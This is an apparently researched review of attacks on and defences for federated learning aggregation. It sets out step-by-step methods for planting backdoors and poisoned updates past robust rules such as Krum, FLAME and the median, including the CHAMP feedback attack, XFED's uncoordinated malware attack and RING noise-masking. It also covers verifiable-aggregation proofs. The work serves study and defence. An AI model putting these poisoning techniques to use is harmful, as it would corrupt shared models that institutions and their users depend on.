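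Stronger assumptions can avoid some of these limits. The *Vital Role* analysis shows that ARC can beat the general lower bound on the remaining error if the honest clients' gradients are bounded at the starting model. Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's error stays bounded however many clients are malicious, because the aggregator relies on a clean dataset that does not come from the clients. But their proof assumes that this dataset and all the clients' data come from one distribution, and that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. The bound also grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of $d$ to the number of clean examples, so 100 examples guarantee little for a model with millions of weights. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a clean dataset, but to turn clients'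 updates towards the trusted direction. Its proof covers non-IID data and neural networks, and relaxes the usual limit on the share of attackers.

### Millions of weights

Rules that treat each weight separately also let an attacker's small shifts add up. Shifting one weight by 0.001 has almost no effect, but shifting each of a million weights by 0.001 produces a change of length 1, because length grows with the square root of the number of weights. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is the share of malicious updates, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of honest updates in any one direction, and $d$ is the number of weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the unavoidable worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean as about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, compared with an optimum of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a million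 weights, that error is about 1,000 times the optimum.

An aggregation rule with a small coefficient $\kappa$ can still have a large error when updates have many dimensions, because $\kappa$ multiplies the total variance. If honest updates have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, the total variance is $d\sigma^2$, and the rule may be wrong by $\sigma\sqrt{\kappa d}$.

Better rules are designed to find the direction in which the attackers are pushing the average. To shift the average by $b$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients has to send updates about $b/\varepsilon$ away from the rest, which adds roughly $\varepsilon(b/\varepsilon)^2 = b^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. If the aggregator removes updates until no direction has a variance much above $\sigma^2$, then $b$ can't be much more than $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, however many weights the model has.

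Until recently, this was too slow for large models, because the computation grew at least with the square of $d$. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, which achieves nearly optimal error with computation roughly proportional to $nd$. It uses a fast randomised method to find the direction of greatest variance, removes updates that lie too far out along it, and repeats this until it passes a convergence check. Earlier versions compared updates with a threshold that the aggregator had to calculate from clean training runs, which it may not have. RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the earlier method with 1,000 weights and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

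The proof assumes that fewer than one in twelve updates are malicious, although RandEigen worked in tests where one in five were malicious. Its error still depends on $\sigma$, which is large when honest clients have very different data.

### Backdoors within the bound

All these theorems limit how far the result can be from the honest average, but they don't determine what the model will do on a particular input. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, a small change to a model's weights can plant a backdoor if small changes to an input can make the model give the wrong answer. Most neural networks are vulnerable to such input changes. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack might succeed without shifting the average much in any one step.

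The honest average may contain a backdoor, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A perfectly robust aggregation rule would have reproduced the backdoor.

Some aggregation rules stop some backdoors. In the film-review model, the attacker's −0.05 for the word "Lanthimos" could pass a norm bound, but the median of that value and the other nine clients' zeros is 0. The median would also remove what an honest client had learned about the word if no other client had reviews of Lanthimos's films. These rules protect large networks less, because each weight affects many inputs. Honest clients therefore send a range of values for each weight, and an attacker can choose a harmful value within that range.

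## How well does robust aggregation withstand attackers who know the rule?

Attackers who know how the aggregator combines updates can send values that honest clients might have sent, rather than an outlier like +29.1, and push in the same direction every round. Their shifts add up over the rounds, whereas honest updates fall on both sides of their average, so their differences from it largely cancel out.

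Attackers can slow training under Krum without sending unusual values. Suppose five honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and two attackers each send 0.1. Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then returns the update with the lowest score. Each 0.1 has two identical neighbours and a third at a distance of 0.1, so it scores 0.01. The updates of 0.2 and 0.3 each score 0.02. Krum therefore returns 0.1, less than half the honest average of 0.22. No filter could identify the attackers' updates by their values, because an honest client also sent 0.1.

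Keeping the aggregation rule secret is a weak defence against adaptive attacks. Clients need to know the rule to check the aggregator's work, as in the verifiable protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues. Some recent attacks also succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the rule.

### Staying within the spread

The best-known early attack of this kind is *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain how it works. For each weight, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and all send a value $z$ standard deviations from the mean, where

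$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of attackers and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and try to lower a weight. A majority is 26 clients, so the median lands on the attackers' value if 16 of the 40 honest clients send even lower values. Those 16 are 40 percent of the honest clients, and 40 percent of a bell curve lies more than 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so $z = 0.25$.

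In a large group, the right-hand side is close to $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the malicious share. The possible shift depends heavily on that share:

| Malicious share | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.001 |
| 10 percent | 0.14 |
| 20 percent | 0.32 |
| 40 percent | 0.97 |

The attackers can shift every weight in this way at once.

The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, do not assume a bell curve. The attackers start from the average honest update $\bar\Delta$ and move in a harmful direction $p$, sending $\bar\Delta + \gamma p$. Min-Max uses the largest $\gamma$ for which

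$$\max_i \lVert \bar\Delta + \gamma p - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert ,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are honest clients. The malicious update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances.

Most robust rules limit how far the result can be from the average of the honest updates, but they don't guarantee that it points the same way. A small error does the most damage late in training, when the honest average is close to zero but clients' updates still differ. If the average is +0.02 and the rule can be off by 0.05, the result can be −0.03, which moves the model backwards. Inner product manipulation, an attack from 2020, exploits this.

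### A benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences

Researchers usually test a new defence against a handful of attacks they choose themselves. To get a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. The tasks were MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with IID and non-IID data. Some attackers knew only their own update, and others knew all the honest ones.

Simple attacks sometimes did more damage than sophisticated ones. Averaged over the defences, sending random noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2 to 50.3 percent, while A Little Is Enough reduced it only to 70.1. On MNIST, however, A Little Is Enough was one of the strongest attacks and cut accuracy from 95.1 to 57.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weak result on CIFAR-10 to the formula for $z$, which gave values that were too small. A real attacker could try larger values, so the CIFAR-10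 result probably understates the danger.

Some robust rules did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Under untargeted attacks on MNIST, plain averaging averaged 62.4 percent accuracy. Krum, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean all scored lower, although they beat plain averaging on CIFAR-10. Bucketing combined with Krum came last on both datasets, possibly because bucketing raises the share of bad inputs.

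FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks, scoring 92.0 percent on MNIST and 72.0 percent on CIFAR-10. DnC, which removes updates that lie far out along the direction of greatest variance, came second on both. With non-IID data, FLTrust still averaged about 80 percent across the two datasets, while the next-best defences averaged about 66 percent.

The ranking was different for backdoors. On CIFAR-10, Krum held the average attack success rate to 9.0 percent, compared with 57.9 percent under plain averaging and 54.5 percent under both the median and norm clipping. Yet in the comparison by Sentinel's designers, Krum had let through nearly every backdoor.

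In a separate test with 50 clients on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24. Accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 percent with Krum but only about 1 percent with FLTrust or DnC.

### Getting a backdoor past Krum

Krum's good result against backdoors is weak evidence of how it performs against an attacker who can test an update before sending it. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies such an attacker, which knows the aggregation rule and its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. The main experiments used 20 clients with IID data from CIFAR-10.

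Against Krum, the attack works as follows:

1. The malicious clients train a backdoored model and average their updates. They will all send the same update, which lowers its Krum score because identical updates are at distance zero from one another.
2. The attacker runs Krum on its own machine to see whether it would select this update.
3. If not, the attacker mixes the malicious update $\Delta_m$ with the honest average $\Delta_h$ and sends $\alpha\Delta_m + (1-\alpha)\Delta_h$.
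4. It searches for the largest $\alpha$ that Krum still accepts, halving the interval up to ten times.

One malicious client achieved an attack success rate of 97.3 percent. Norm clipping was even easier to beat, because the attacker only has to scale its update to exactly the permitted norm. One client achieved a 90.5 percent success rate that way.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven of the attacks, so their claim to have broken the other six defences is a prediction. One of the seven targeted FLAME, a popular defence against backdoors that groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. Two malicious clients raised the attack success rate against FLAME to 55.6 percent, and eight raised it to 98.3 percent. Multi-Metrics, the most resistant of the seven defences tested, failed against four malicious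 clients.

The assumption that an attacker sees everyone's updates in advance is strong. Fenaux and colleagues defend it by comparison with cryptography, where designers plan for the strongest opponent so that they don't have to guess what a real one knows.

### Learning from the global model

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) showed in *Stealth by Conformity* that an attacker can beat Krum with much less information. In their attack, CHAMP, the attacker doesn't know the rule and sees only the global model that the aggregator sends out. The attacker uses each new model to work out whether its last update was accepted.

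To do this, the attacker trains six small models on its own data, three with a backdoor and three without. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their answers to inputs containing the trigger. Applied to the global model, the classifier gives a score $v_t$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how far the backdoor has taken hold. The attacker trains its next update to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha_t\, \mathcal L_{\text{distance}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \bar v_t ,$$

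where $\bar v_t$ is the average score over the last few rounds and $\mathcal L_{\text{distance}}$ measures how far the attacker's model is from the global one. If the aggregator seems to be rejecting the updates, $\alpha_t$ rises and the attacker stays closer to the global model. Once the backdoor begins to take hold, $\alpha_t$ falls and the attacker pushes harder.

The experiments had ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious. An ordinary data poisoner, which just trained on pictures with a trigger, made a useful comparison. These were the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

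| Rule | Ordinary data poisoning | CHAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 3.1 | 100 |
| MultiKrum | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by trimming) | 0.8 | 82.1 |
| Median | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 23.1 | 37.4 |

Rules that accept or reject whole updates stopped the ordinary attack almost completely, but failed badly against CHAMP, an attack that learns to get its updates accepted. Switching to CHAMP made less difference against the median and trimmed mean, because they never fully accept or reject a client. On Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP was slightly less effective than ordinary poisoning against both.

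McGaughey and colleagues report the best of three distance measures for each rule, a choice that an attacker who doesn't know the rule couldn't make. That choice doesn't account for the result, because one of the three measures, the Huber loss, alone reached 100 percent against Krum and more than 80 percent against MultiKrum and Bulyan.

The comparison also shows how attestation and robust aggregation could help each other. CHAMP adds a term to the training objective, so a client running an attested program couldn't use it. The client would have to poison its data instead, and Krum largely stopped that in this experiment. However, Krum reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1 to 47.9 percent. A more sophisticated data-poisoning attack, such as one that optimises its trigger, might also do better than the simple one tested here.

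### Attackers who never communicate

Many attacks require the malicious clients to share information and agree on an update. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack without this requirement. Malware infects many devices, but each device acts alone and has no information about the aggregation rule or any other client's update.

Each infected client trains normally and then shifts the result in the opposite direction. It has to guess how large a shift will pass as normal. XFED takes the changes in the global model from past rounds and calculates, for each weight, their median and their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The size of the shift is

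$$\mu = \lVert \mathrm{med} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mad} \rVert .$$

With $\lambda = 4$, the shift is larger than a typical change, but Mouri and colleagues argue that it is still within a range that robust rules tend to accept. The attackers don't need to communicate because they all received the same sequence of global models.

The researchers tested XFED, an untargeted attack, on six datasets, five of them with IID data, and normally made 20 percent of the clients malicious. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 76.5 percentage points, from 86.5 to 10.0 percent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The loss was 67.5 points with FLAME, 51.2 with the trimmed mean, 26.1 with the median, 21.9 with MultiKrum and 8.8 with FLTrust. XFED also outperformed the older attacks in most cases in a simulation where 500 of 50,000 clients took part in each round.

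On MNIST, five of the defences, including FLAME, failed when 5 percent of the clients were malicious. FLTrust still worked when 30 percent were malicious, but it needs a well-chosen clean dataset. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 percent as the researchers made the clean dataset less balanced across classes.

### Backdoors hidden in privacy noise

Some clients add random noise to their updates for differential privacy, and several earlier studies found that this noise also weakens backdoors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, used such noise to hide an attack called RING. Malicious clients add noise that looks normal in each update but cancels out in the sum.

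Each attacker $j$ draws a random value $r_j$, and the group subtracts its average, so that attacker $j$ adds

$$\zeta_j = r_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k ,$$

where $m$ is the number of attackers in the group. Suppose four attackers each want to send −0.05 and draw 0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. The average is 0.2, so they add 0.6, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. They send 0.55, −0.55, 0.15 and −0.35, which look unrelated but add up to −0.20, exactly four times −0.05.

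Li and colleagues simulated 120 clients, of whom 30 took part in each round and 20 percent were malicious. The attackers did not know which defence the aggregator used. The experiments covered three image datasets and a tweet sentiment task, all with non-IID data. The RING attack averaged a 90.3 percent success rate against six defences. Attackers who added the prescribed noise averaged 57.5 percent, and those who added none averaged 51.9 percent because their updates often stood out.

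In one MNIST test with six attackers in each round, MultiKrum kept 97 percent of the malicious updates and only 42 percent of the honest ones, even though the researchers had given it the number of attackers.

RING is weaker when there are only two attackers, because one adds exactly the opposite of what the other adds, which makes the pair easy to spot. In that case MESAS, a defence that combines six statistical tests, kept the attack success rate on MNIST to 3.9 percent. The attack also needs enough noise from honest clients to conceal it. When clients used less noise on MNIST, RING succeeded only 11 to 14 percent of the time against MultiKrum, FLAME and FreqFed, a defence that looks for unusual frequency patterns.

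Attestation would weaken this attack. ExclaveFL records whether each client ran the prescribed noise step, so an attested client would have to add ordinary noise. With ordinary noise, the attack still succeeded more than half the time on average.

### Which rules hold up?

The results in this table are for CIFAR-10, in percent or percentage points, except for the last column. A dash means the researchers did not report a test.

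| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, benchmark | Backdoor success, benchmark | Accuracy lost to XFED | Backdoor success, CHAMP | Malicious clients needed with full knowledge, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.2 | 57.9 | 76.5 | – | 1 |
| Norm clipping | 65.4 | 54.5 | – | – | 1 |
| Median | 68.8 | 54.5 | 26.1 | 29.4 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8 | 62.2 | 51.2 | 37.4 | – |
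| Krum | 60.2 | 9.0 | – | 100 | 1 |
| MultiKrum | 64.6 | 8.6 | 21.9 | 83.0 | – |
| FLAME | 67.4 | 17.9 | 67.5 | – | 2 |
| DnC | 69.8 | 17.6 | – | – | – |
| FLTrust | 72.0 | 46.3 | 8.8 | – | – |

Two independent groups found that FLTrust has the best record against untargeted attacks. But it let many backdoors through in the benchmark, and it was not tested against CHAMP or the attacker with full knowledge. An attacker who knows the rule can send a partly harmful update and still receive some trust. For example, if the trusted update is (0.3, 0.4), a client that sends (4, −2) gets a trust score of 0.18, even though it pushes the second weight the wrong way.

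When the aggregator has no clean data, Mouri and colleagues recommend MultiKrum against untargeted attacks if fewer than 20 percent of the clients are malicious. The median is a reasonable second choice. The MultiKrum recommendation applies only to the untargeted attacks they studied, and CHAMP got a backdoor past MultiKrum with one client in ten malicious.

FLAME and Krum are the clearest examples of defences that perform well against existing attacks but fail against new ones. DnC may seem robust only because no one has yet found an adaptive attack that defeats it.

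### Adding a clean-up step

Fenaux and colleagues think no single type of defence can work. Robust rules catch updates that are far from the honest average but let small changes through. Fine-tuning the global model on clean data can erase small changes, but it can't erase large ones without also destroying what the model has learned. They therefore have the aggregator apply a robust rule and then fine-tune the result on a small clean dataset.

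In the experiments, this dataset had 2,000 pictures, fewer than the average client held. Fine-tuning and Krum each failed against one malicious client when used alone. Together they kept the attack success rate to 26.9 percent when eight of 20 clients were malicious. Fine-tuning with FLAME kept it to 13.7 percent, and fine-tuning with Multi-Metrics to 35.5 percent. All three combinations also held up on non-IID data and on MNIST. However, adding fine-tuning does not make every rule effective. Norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, and a median-based rule with fine-tuning failed against two.

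Fenaux and colleagues call their three best combinations undefeated, but they count a defence as successful if the backdoor works on less than 50 percent of the attacker's inputs. A backdoor that works on more than a third of them could still be useful to the attacker. The combined defence also lowered accuracy to between 74.9 and 79.6 percent across the three models, compared with 83.0 percent for an undefended model with one attacker.

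A bigger concern is that the attack may have been too weak. The researchers argue that an attack that is optimal against the robust rule is also optimal against the combined defence. Their argument assumes that whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends only on the distance from the honest average. In the film-review model, fine-tuning on reviews that never mention Lanthimos would not alter the weight for his name, however small the attacker's change was. Nobody outside the group has yet reported an attack designed for the combined defence.

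### How realistic are the tests?

Most of these experiments assume that 10 to 40 percent of clients are malicious. This is plausible for a group of institutions, because one dishonest hospital among ten is already 10 percent. It is a much stronger assumption for phones, as Mouri and colleagues acknowledge.

The datasets are also small and similar to one another, yet results on one don't always hold on another. Two full-knowledge attackers were enough to defeat FLAME on CIFAR-10, but it took eight on MNIST. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the smaller model used for MNIST left less room to hide a backdoor. A model with billions of weights might leave more room, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

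In experiments, training is often short and the attacker is usually present throughout. CHAMP's experiments lasted 50 or 100 rounds, far fewer than typical training on phones, and the malicious client took part in every round. An attacker whose phone joins only once can't learn from the result. XFED also needs a series of past global models, so infected phones would have to receive or collect them.

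Defences often have settings that suit the data their designers tested them on. In the benchmark, FoolsGold, which looks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, could not run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't fit. Zhang and colleagues also found that DeepSight, which examines each model's behaviour in detail, took 1.7 million times as long per round as plain averaging. Researchers presenting an attack, in turn, can choose the defences and settings that show it at its best.

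Most tests also keep the number of attackers fixed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that malicious clients could behave honestly for several rounds to earn trust and then all attack at once. A defence that always discards the same number of updates would lose honest updates before the attack and let some malicious ones through during it. Their own defence needs at least two clients that the aggregator already knows to be honest.

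### Broken rules or unrealistic attackers?

Mouri and colleagues conclude that federated learning is much less secure than people thought. They reject the view, which they attribute to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. They cite Triada and Joker, two malware families that quietly infected Android phones, as precedents for their scenario.

But XFED rebuts only part of the case for simple rules. It shows that infected phones don't have to coordinate, which makes a large attack easier to mount and harder to detect. It doesn't show that anyone could infect 20 percent of the phones, or even 5 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that at most 0.1 percent were infected, and found that a norm bound then kept the accuracy loss to about one percentage point. XFED's main experiments did not test a norm bound on its own, so the two studies don't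 directly contradict each other.

The case for simple aggregation rules is stronger for phones, at least against untargeted attacks. If 0.1 percent of clients are malicious, the attack in A Little Is Enough can shift the median by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. Backdoors on rare inputs remain a risk.

The pessimistic reading is more convincing for institutions. In two independent studies, a single malicious member in a group of 10 or 20 got a backdoor past Krum. A group of institutions can't shrink that member's share by recruiting more phones, but it can make the attack harder by attesting the training program or by agreeing on a clean dataset for FLTrust or fine-tuning.

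There is little evidence yet for either reading in language models. None of these studies fine-tunes one under a robust rule. The closest is the tweet classifier of Li and colleagues, a small network that chooses between two labels and was right only about 60 percent of the time even without an additional defence. Zhao and colleagues used language models, but all their clients were honest, so their experiment doesn't show how well a robust rule withstands clients who adapt to it.

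## How can clients check the aggregator?

A client can send an honest update and still get back a poisoned model, because the aggregator decides what goes into the average. Groups of banks or hospitals often hire an outside company to do the aggregation. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, point out that such a company has no long-term stake in the model. The company might leave out updates to save computing costs, or sabotage some members' updates to favour a rival.

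A corrupted aggregator can:

- leave out an update
- replace an update, or add one of its own
- give an update more or less weight than the clients agreed
- skip the robust aggregation rule, or move its threshold so that it excludes honest clients
- send different models to different clients

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, add that it can work with malicious clients and give their updates preference.

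Clients can't tell from signatures alone whether the aggregator included every update. Suppose hospitals A, B and C send signed updates of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 for one model weight. The sum is 0.06, but the aggregator leaves out A's update and reports 0.03. All three signatures are still valid, and A can't detect the omission from its own update, because 0.03 would be the correct sum if B and C had sent 0.01 and −0.01.

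To check the aggregator, clients need a list of inputs that nobody can change afterwards and a way to verify the result against it. Publishing the updates would provide both but would also expose information about the hospitals' data.

### Checking a sum without seeing the updates

Some commitments can be added up while their contents stay hidden. In a Pedersen commitment, a client with the update $x$ picks a random number $o$ and publishes

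$$C = g^{x} h^{o},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying several commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the updates, because the exponents add up.

Here is a toy version with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, in which everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23:

| Hospital | Update | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | $2^3 \times 3^4 \to 4$ |
| B | 1 | 3 | $2^1 \times 3^3 \to 8$ |
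| C | 2 | 1 | $2^2 \times 3^1 \to 12$ |

The product of the commitments is $4 \times 8 \times 12 = 384$, which leaves a remainder of 16. An honest aggregator announces that the updates add up to 6 and the random numbers to 8. Anyone can compute $2^6 \times 3^8$, which also leaves 16. If the aggregator drops A's update, it announces 3 and 4, and $2^3 \times 3^4$ leaves 4 instead of 16, so the check fails. With numbers this small, the aggregator could search for a false sum that passes, but real systems use groups so large that the search is infeasible.

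The check works only if everyone multiplies all three commitments. If B and C didn't know that A had taken part, they would multiply 8 by 12, get a remainder of 4 and accept the false sum.

The same method works for weighted averages. If hospital A has twice as many training examples as each of the others, the clients square its commitment before multiplying the commitments together, so an aggregator that changes the weights also fails the check.

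A homomorphic authenticator does a similar job with secret keys. Each client attaches a tag to its update, and the aggregator adds up the tags along with the updates. Suppose the hospitals share the secret numbers $a = 7$ and $b = 2$, 5 and 4, and each computes its tag as $ax + b$, where $x$ is its update. The tags are 23, 12 and 18, which add up to 53. The hospitals expect $7 \times 6 + 11 = 53$, so an honest result passes. If the aggregator leaves out A, it can offer a sum of 3 and a total tag of 30, but the hospitals expect $7 \times 3 + 11 = 32$. A real scheme would use very large numbers and new values of $b$ in every round.

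This arithmetic takes much less computation than working with commitments. But only someone with the keys can check the result, and a single dishonest hospital could give the keys to the aggregator, which could then forge a tag for any sum.

Several older systems, including VerifyNet and VeriFL, use homomorphic hashes, which combine in the same way as the commitments. These systems take longer as the model grows. Qin and colleagues found that LightVeriFL, a more recent system that can check several rounds in one batch, took 1,934 seconds per round for the image classifier ResNet-18.

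All these methods check a sum, and a correct sum can still include the +29.1 from the model replacement example. Robust rules such as the median also compare and sort updates, and it is far harder to prove that those steps were done correctly.

### Proving that the aggregator applied a robust rule

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, is the protocol with the append-only board of signed commitments. It offers a proof for a complete robust rule, and a round runs as follows:

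1. Each client scales its update to a standard length. It commits to every number in the scaled update and to the original length, posts the commitments, and sends their contents to the aggregator.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the reference. This is 1 for updates that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
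4. It excludes every update whose similarity is below a public threshold.
5. It restores the remaining updates to their original lengths and averages them.

Suppose a model has two weights. Three honest clients send (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4), and an attacker sends (−0.3, −0.4). Scaled to length 1, the four updates add up to (1.4, 1.4), which serves as the reference. The honest updates each have a similarity of 0.99 to the reference, and the attacker's has −0.99. With a threshold of 0.903, the value Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their speed tests, the aggregator excludes the attacker's update and averages the other three to get (0.33, 0.37).

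It then has to prove all this without publishing the updates. Calculating a cosine involves division and square roots, which are expensive in a zero-knowledge proof. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore square the inequality. If $u_i$ is a scaled update, $\bar u$ is the reference and $T$ is the threshold, the aggregator accepts the update when

$$(\bar u \cdot u_i)^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert \bar u \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar u \cdot u_i \ge 0 .$$

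The second condition is needed because squaring removes the sign. For an honest client in the example, $\bar u \cdot u_i$ is 1.96, and its square, 3.84, exceeds the right-hand side of 3.20. For the attacker, the dot product is −1.96, which has the same square.

For each client, the aggregator commits to a hidden digit: 1 if it accepted the client's update, 0 if it excluded the update. It then proves that the similarities follow from the posted commitments, that it set each digit by applying the threshold, and that the new model is the average of the accepted updates. Multiplying the commitments to the digits gives a commitment to the number of accepted clients, so the aggregator can prove that it divided by the right number without revealing that number.

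Verifiers take the list of inputs from the board, so a proof that leaves out a client fails. The proof also includes the round number, so the aggregator can't reuse a proof from an earlier round.

### What the proof keeps secret

The public learns neither which updates the aggregator excluded nor how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide this partly to deprive attackers of feedback. The benefit may be small, since attackers using McGaughey and colleagues' CHAMP attack get their feedback from the global model. Secrecy also has a drawback for honest clients. A hospital with unusual patients can confirm that the aggregator followed the rule, but it can't find out whether the rule excluded its update.

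The aggregator still receives every update in plaintext. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left this problem out because solving it as well would have been too much for one paper. Hospitals that don't trust the aggregator with their updates would need another system.

The basic version also relies on the aggregator to check that the scaled updates have the standard length. A client colluding with the aggregator could submit a longer update and pull the reference towards itself. An optional proof from each client prevents this.

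A larger weakness is that the rule, as published, checks an update's direction but doesn't cap its length. If the attacker in the example sends (6, 8) instead, its similarity is almost 1, so the aggregator accepts all four updates. The average becomes (1.75, 2.28), five to six times as long as the honest updates, and the proof would still be valid. FLTrust also checks direction, but it shrinks such an update to the length of the trusted one. A norm bound would fix the problem here, and proving it should add little overhead because every client already commits to the length of its update.

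### Accuracy and cost

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule with 10 to 40 percent of the clients malicious. The six attacks included label flipping, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum. The data were handwritten characters, tweets and an artificial dataset. On average, the attacks reduced accuracy by these amounts, compared with plain averaging without an attack:

| Rule | Mean accuracy loss |
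|---|---|
| FLAegis | 0.018 |
| September 2026 protocol | 0.027 |
| Median | 0.028 |
| Krum | 0.041 |

FLAegis, an earlier rule by some of the same researchers, has steps that are impractical to prove. Making the rule provable therefore reduced accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. The protocol's lead over the median is negligible and comes entirely from the handwritten characters. The median lost less on the tweets (0.021 against 0.030) and the artificial data (0.024 against 0.032).

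All six attacks were untargeted, so the experiments don't show whether the rule stops backdoors. It may not, since FLTrust did well against untargeted attacks but let many backdoors through.

At the scale of the prototype, generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and storing them took hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues also estimated the times for a faster library on a large cloud machine:

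| Clients | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These times are acceptable for hospitals that train a small model on scans they spent months collecting. Checking is impractical for large language models because the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of weights. A model with a billion weights and 100 clients would take about a day per round to check, and the clients would also have to post 100 billion commitments.

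### Several aggregators, at least one honest

PRoVEFL divides the aggregator's work among two or more servers, which check one another. Each client splits its update into parts, encrypts them and sends one part to each server. The servers can decrypt only if they all cooperate, so the updates stay private unless every server is corrupt. This gives clients the protection from the aggregator that the September 2026 protocol lacks.

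The servers apply the robust rule to numbers they have multiplied by a secret random factor $r$. If two clients send 3 and 1 and $r$ is 7, the servers decrypt the difference as 14. They learn that the first number is larger, which is enough for sorting, but they don't learn the true difference. Squared distances are all multiplied by 49, so Krum's ranking doesn't change either. Kasyap and colleagues implemented Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust this way, and describe how to add MESAS.

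To make the work checkable, each client also publishes $g^x$ for every number $x$ in its update, where $g = g_0^{\,r}$. For the two clients in the example,

$$\frac{g^{3}}{g^{1}} = g_0^{\,r(3-1)} = g_0^{14},$$

so the other server can confirm that 14 is the right difference. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its share of the decryption and the round stops. A corrupt server can therefore halt the training, but it can't get a false comparison accepted. If all the servers are corrupt, they can read every update.

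The published commitments seem to undermine this privacy. They contain no random number, so anyone who knows $g$ can test guesses about $x$. A weight stored with 24 binary digits has only about 17 million possible values, which a computer can try quickly. Kasyap and colleagues argue that recovering $x$ is as hard as a well-known mathematical problem, but that problem is hard only when $x$ could be almost any enormous number. Pedersen commitments would avoid this weakness, though the checks would have to change to match.

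The amount of communication depends on the aggregation rule. With 200 clients, two servers and a model of 100,000 weights, Krum required 26 gigabytes, the trimmed mean 5.9 and FLTrust 0.5. Kasyap and colleagues' algorithm for Krum checks every weight for every pair of clients, and 200 clients form 19,900 pairs, although they write that the effort of checking doesn't depend on the number of clients.

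In their tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly fell even when 40 percent of the clients were malicious. One of the two attacks was a backdoor, but they report only accuracy for it, not the attack success rate.

### Backdoors as test signals

Qin and colleagues replace cryptographic proofs with a harmless backdoor that a client plants to see whether the aggregator counted its update. In each round, a secret schedule makes one client the verifier:

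1. The verifier puts a small pattern of two by two pixels on some of its pictures and gives them a label of its choice, such as "bird".
2. It trains on its normal data, calculates a second gradient from the marked pictures, multiplies that gradient by ten and adds it to its update.
3. The aggregator combines the updates and sends out the new model.
4. The verifier tests the model on the marked pictures. If the model labels at least 70 percent of them "bird", the verifier accepts the round.

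The backdoor fades as other clients continue training, so it rarely interferes with later rounds. After the last round, the clients fine-tune the model on clean data to remove what is left of the backdoor.

In experiments on three image datasets, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 70 percent when the aggregator was honest and dropped to about 10 percent when it left out the verifier's update. For ResNet-18, the method took about one second per round and sent no extra data.

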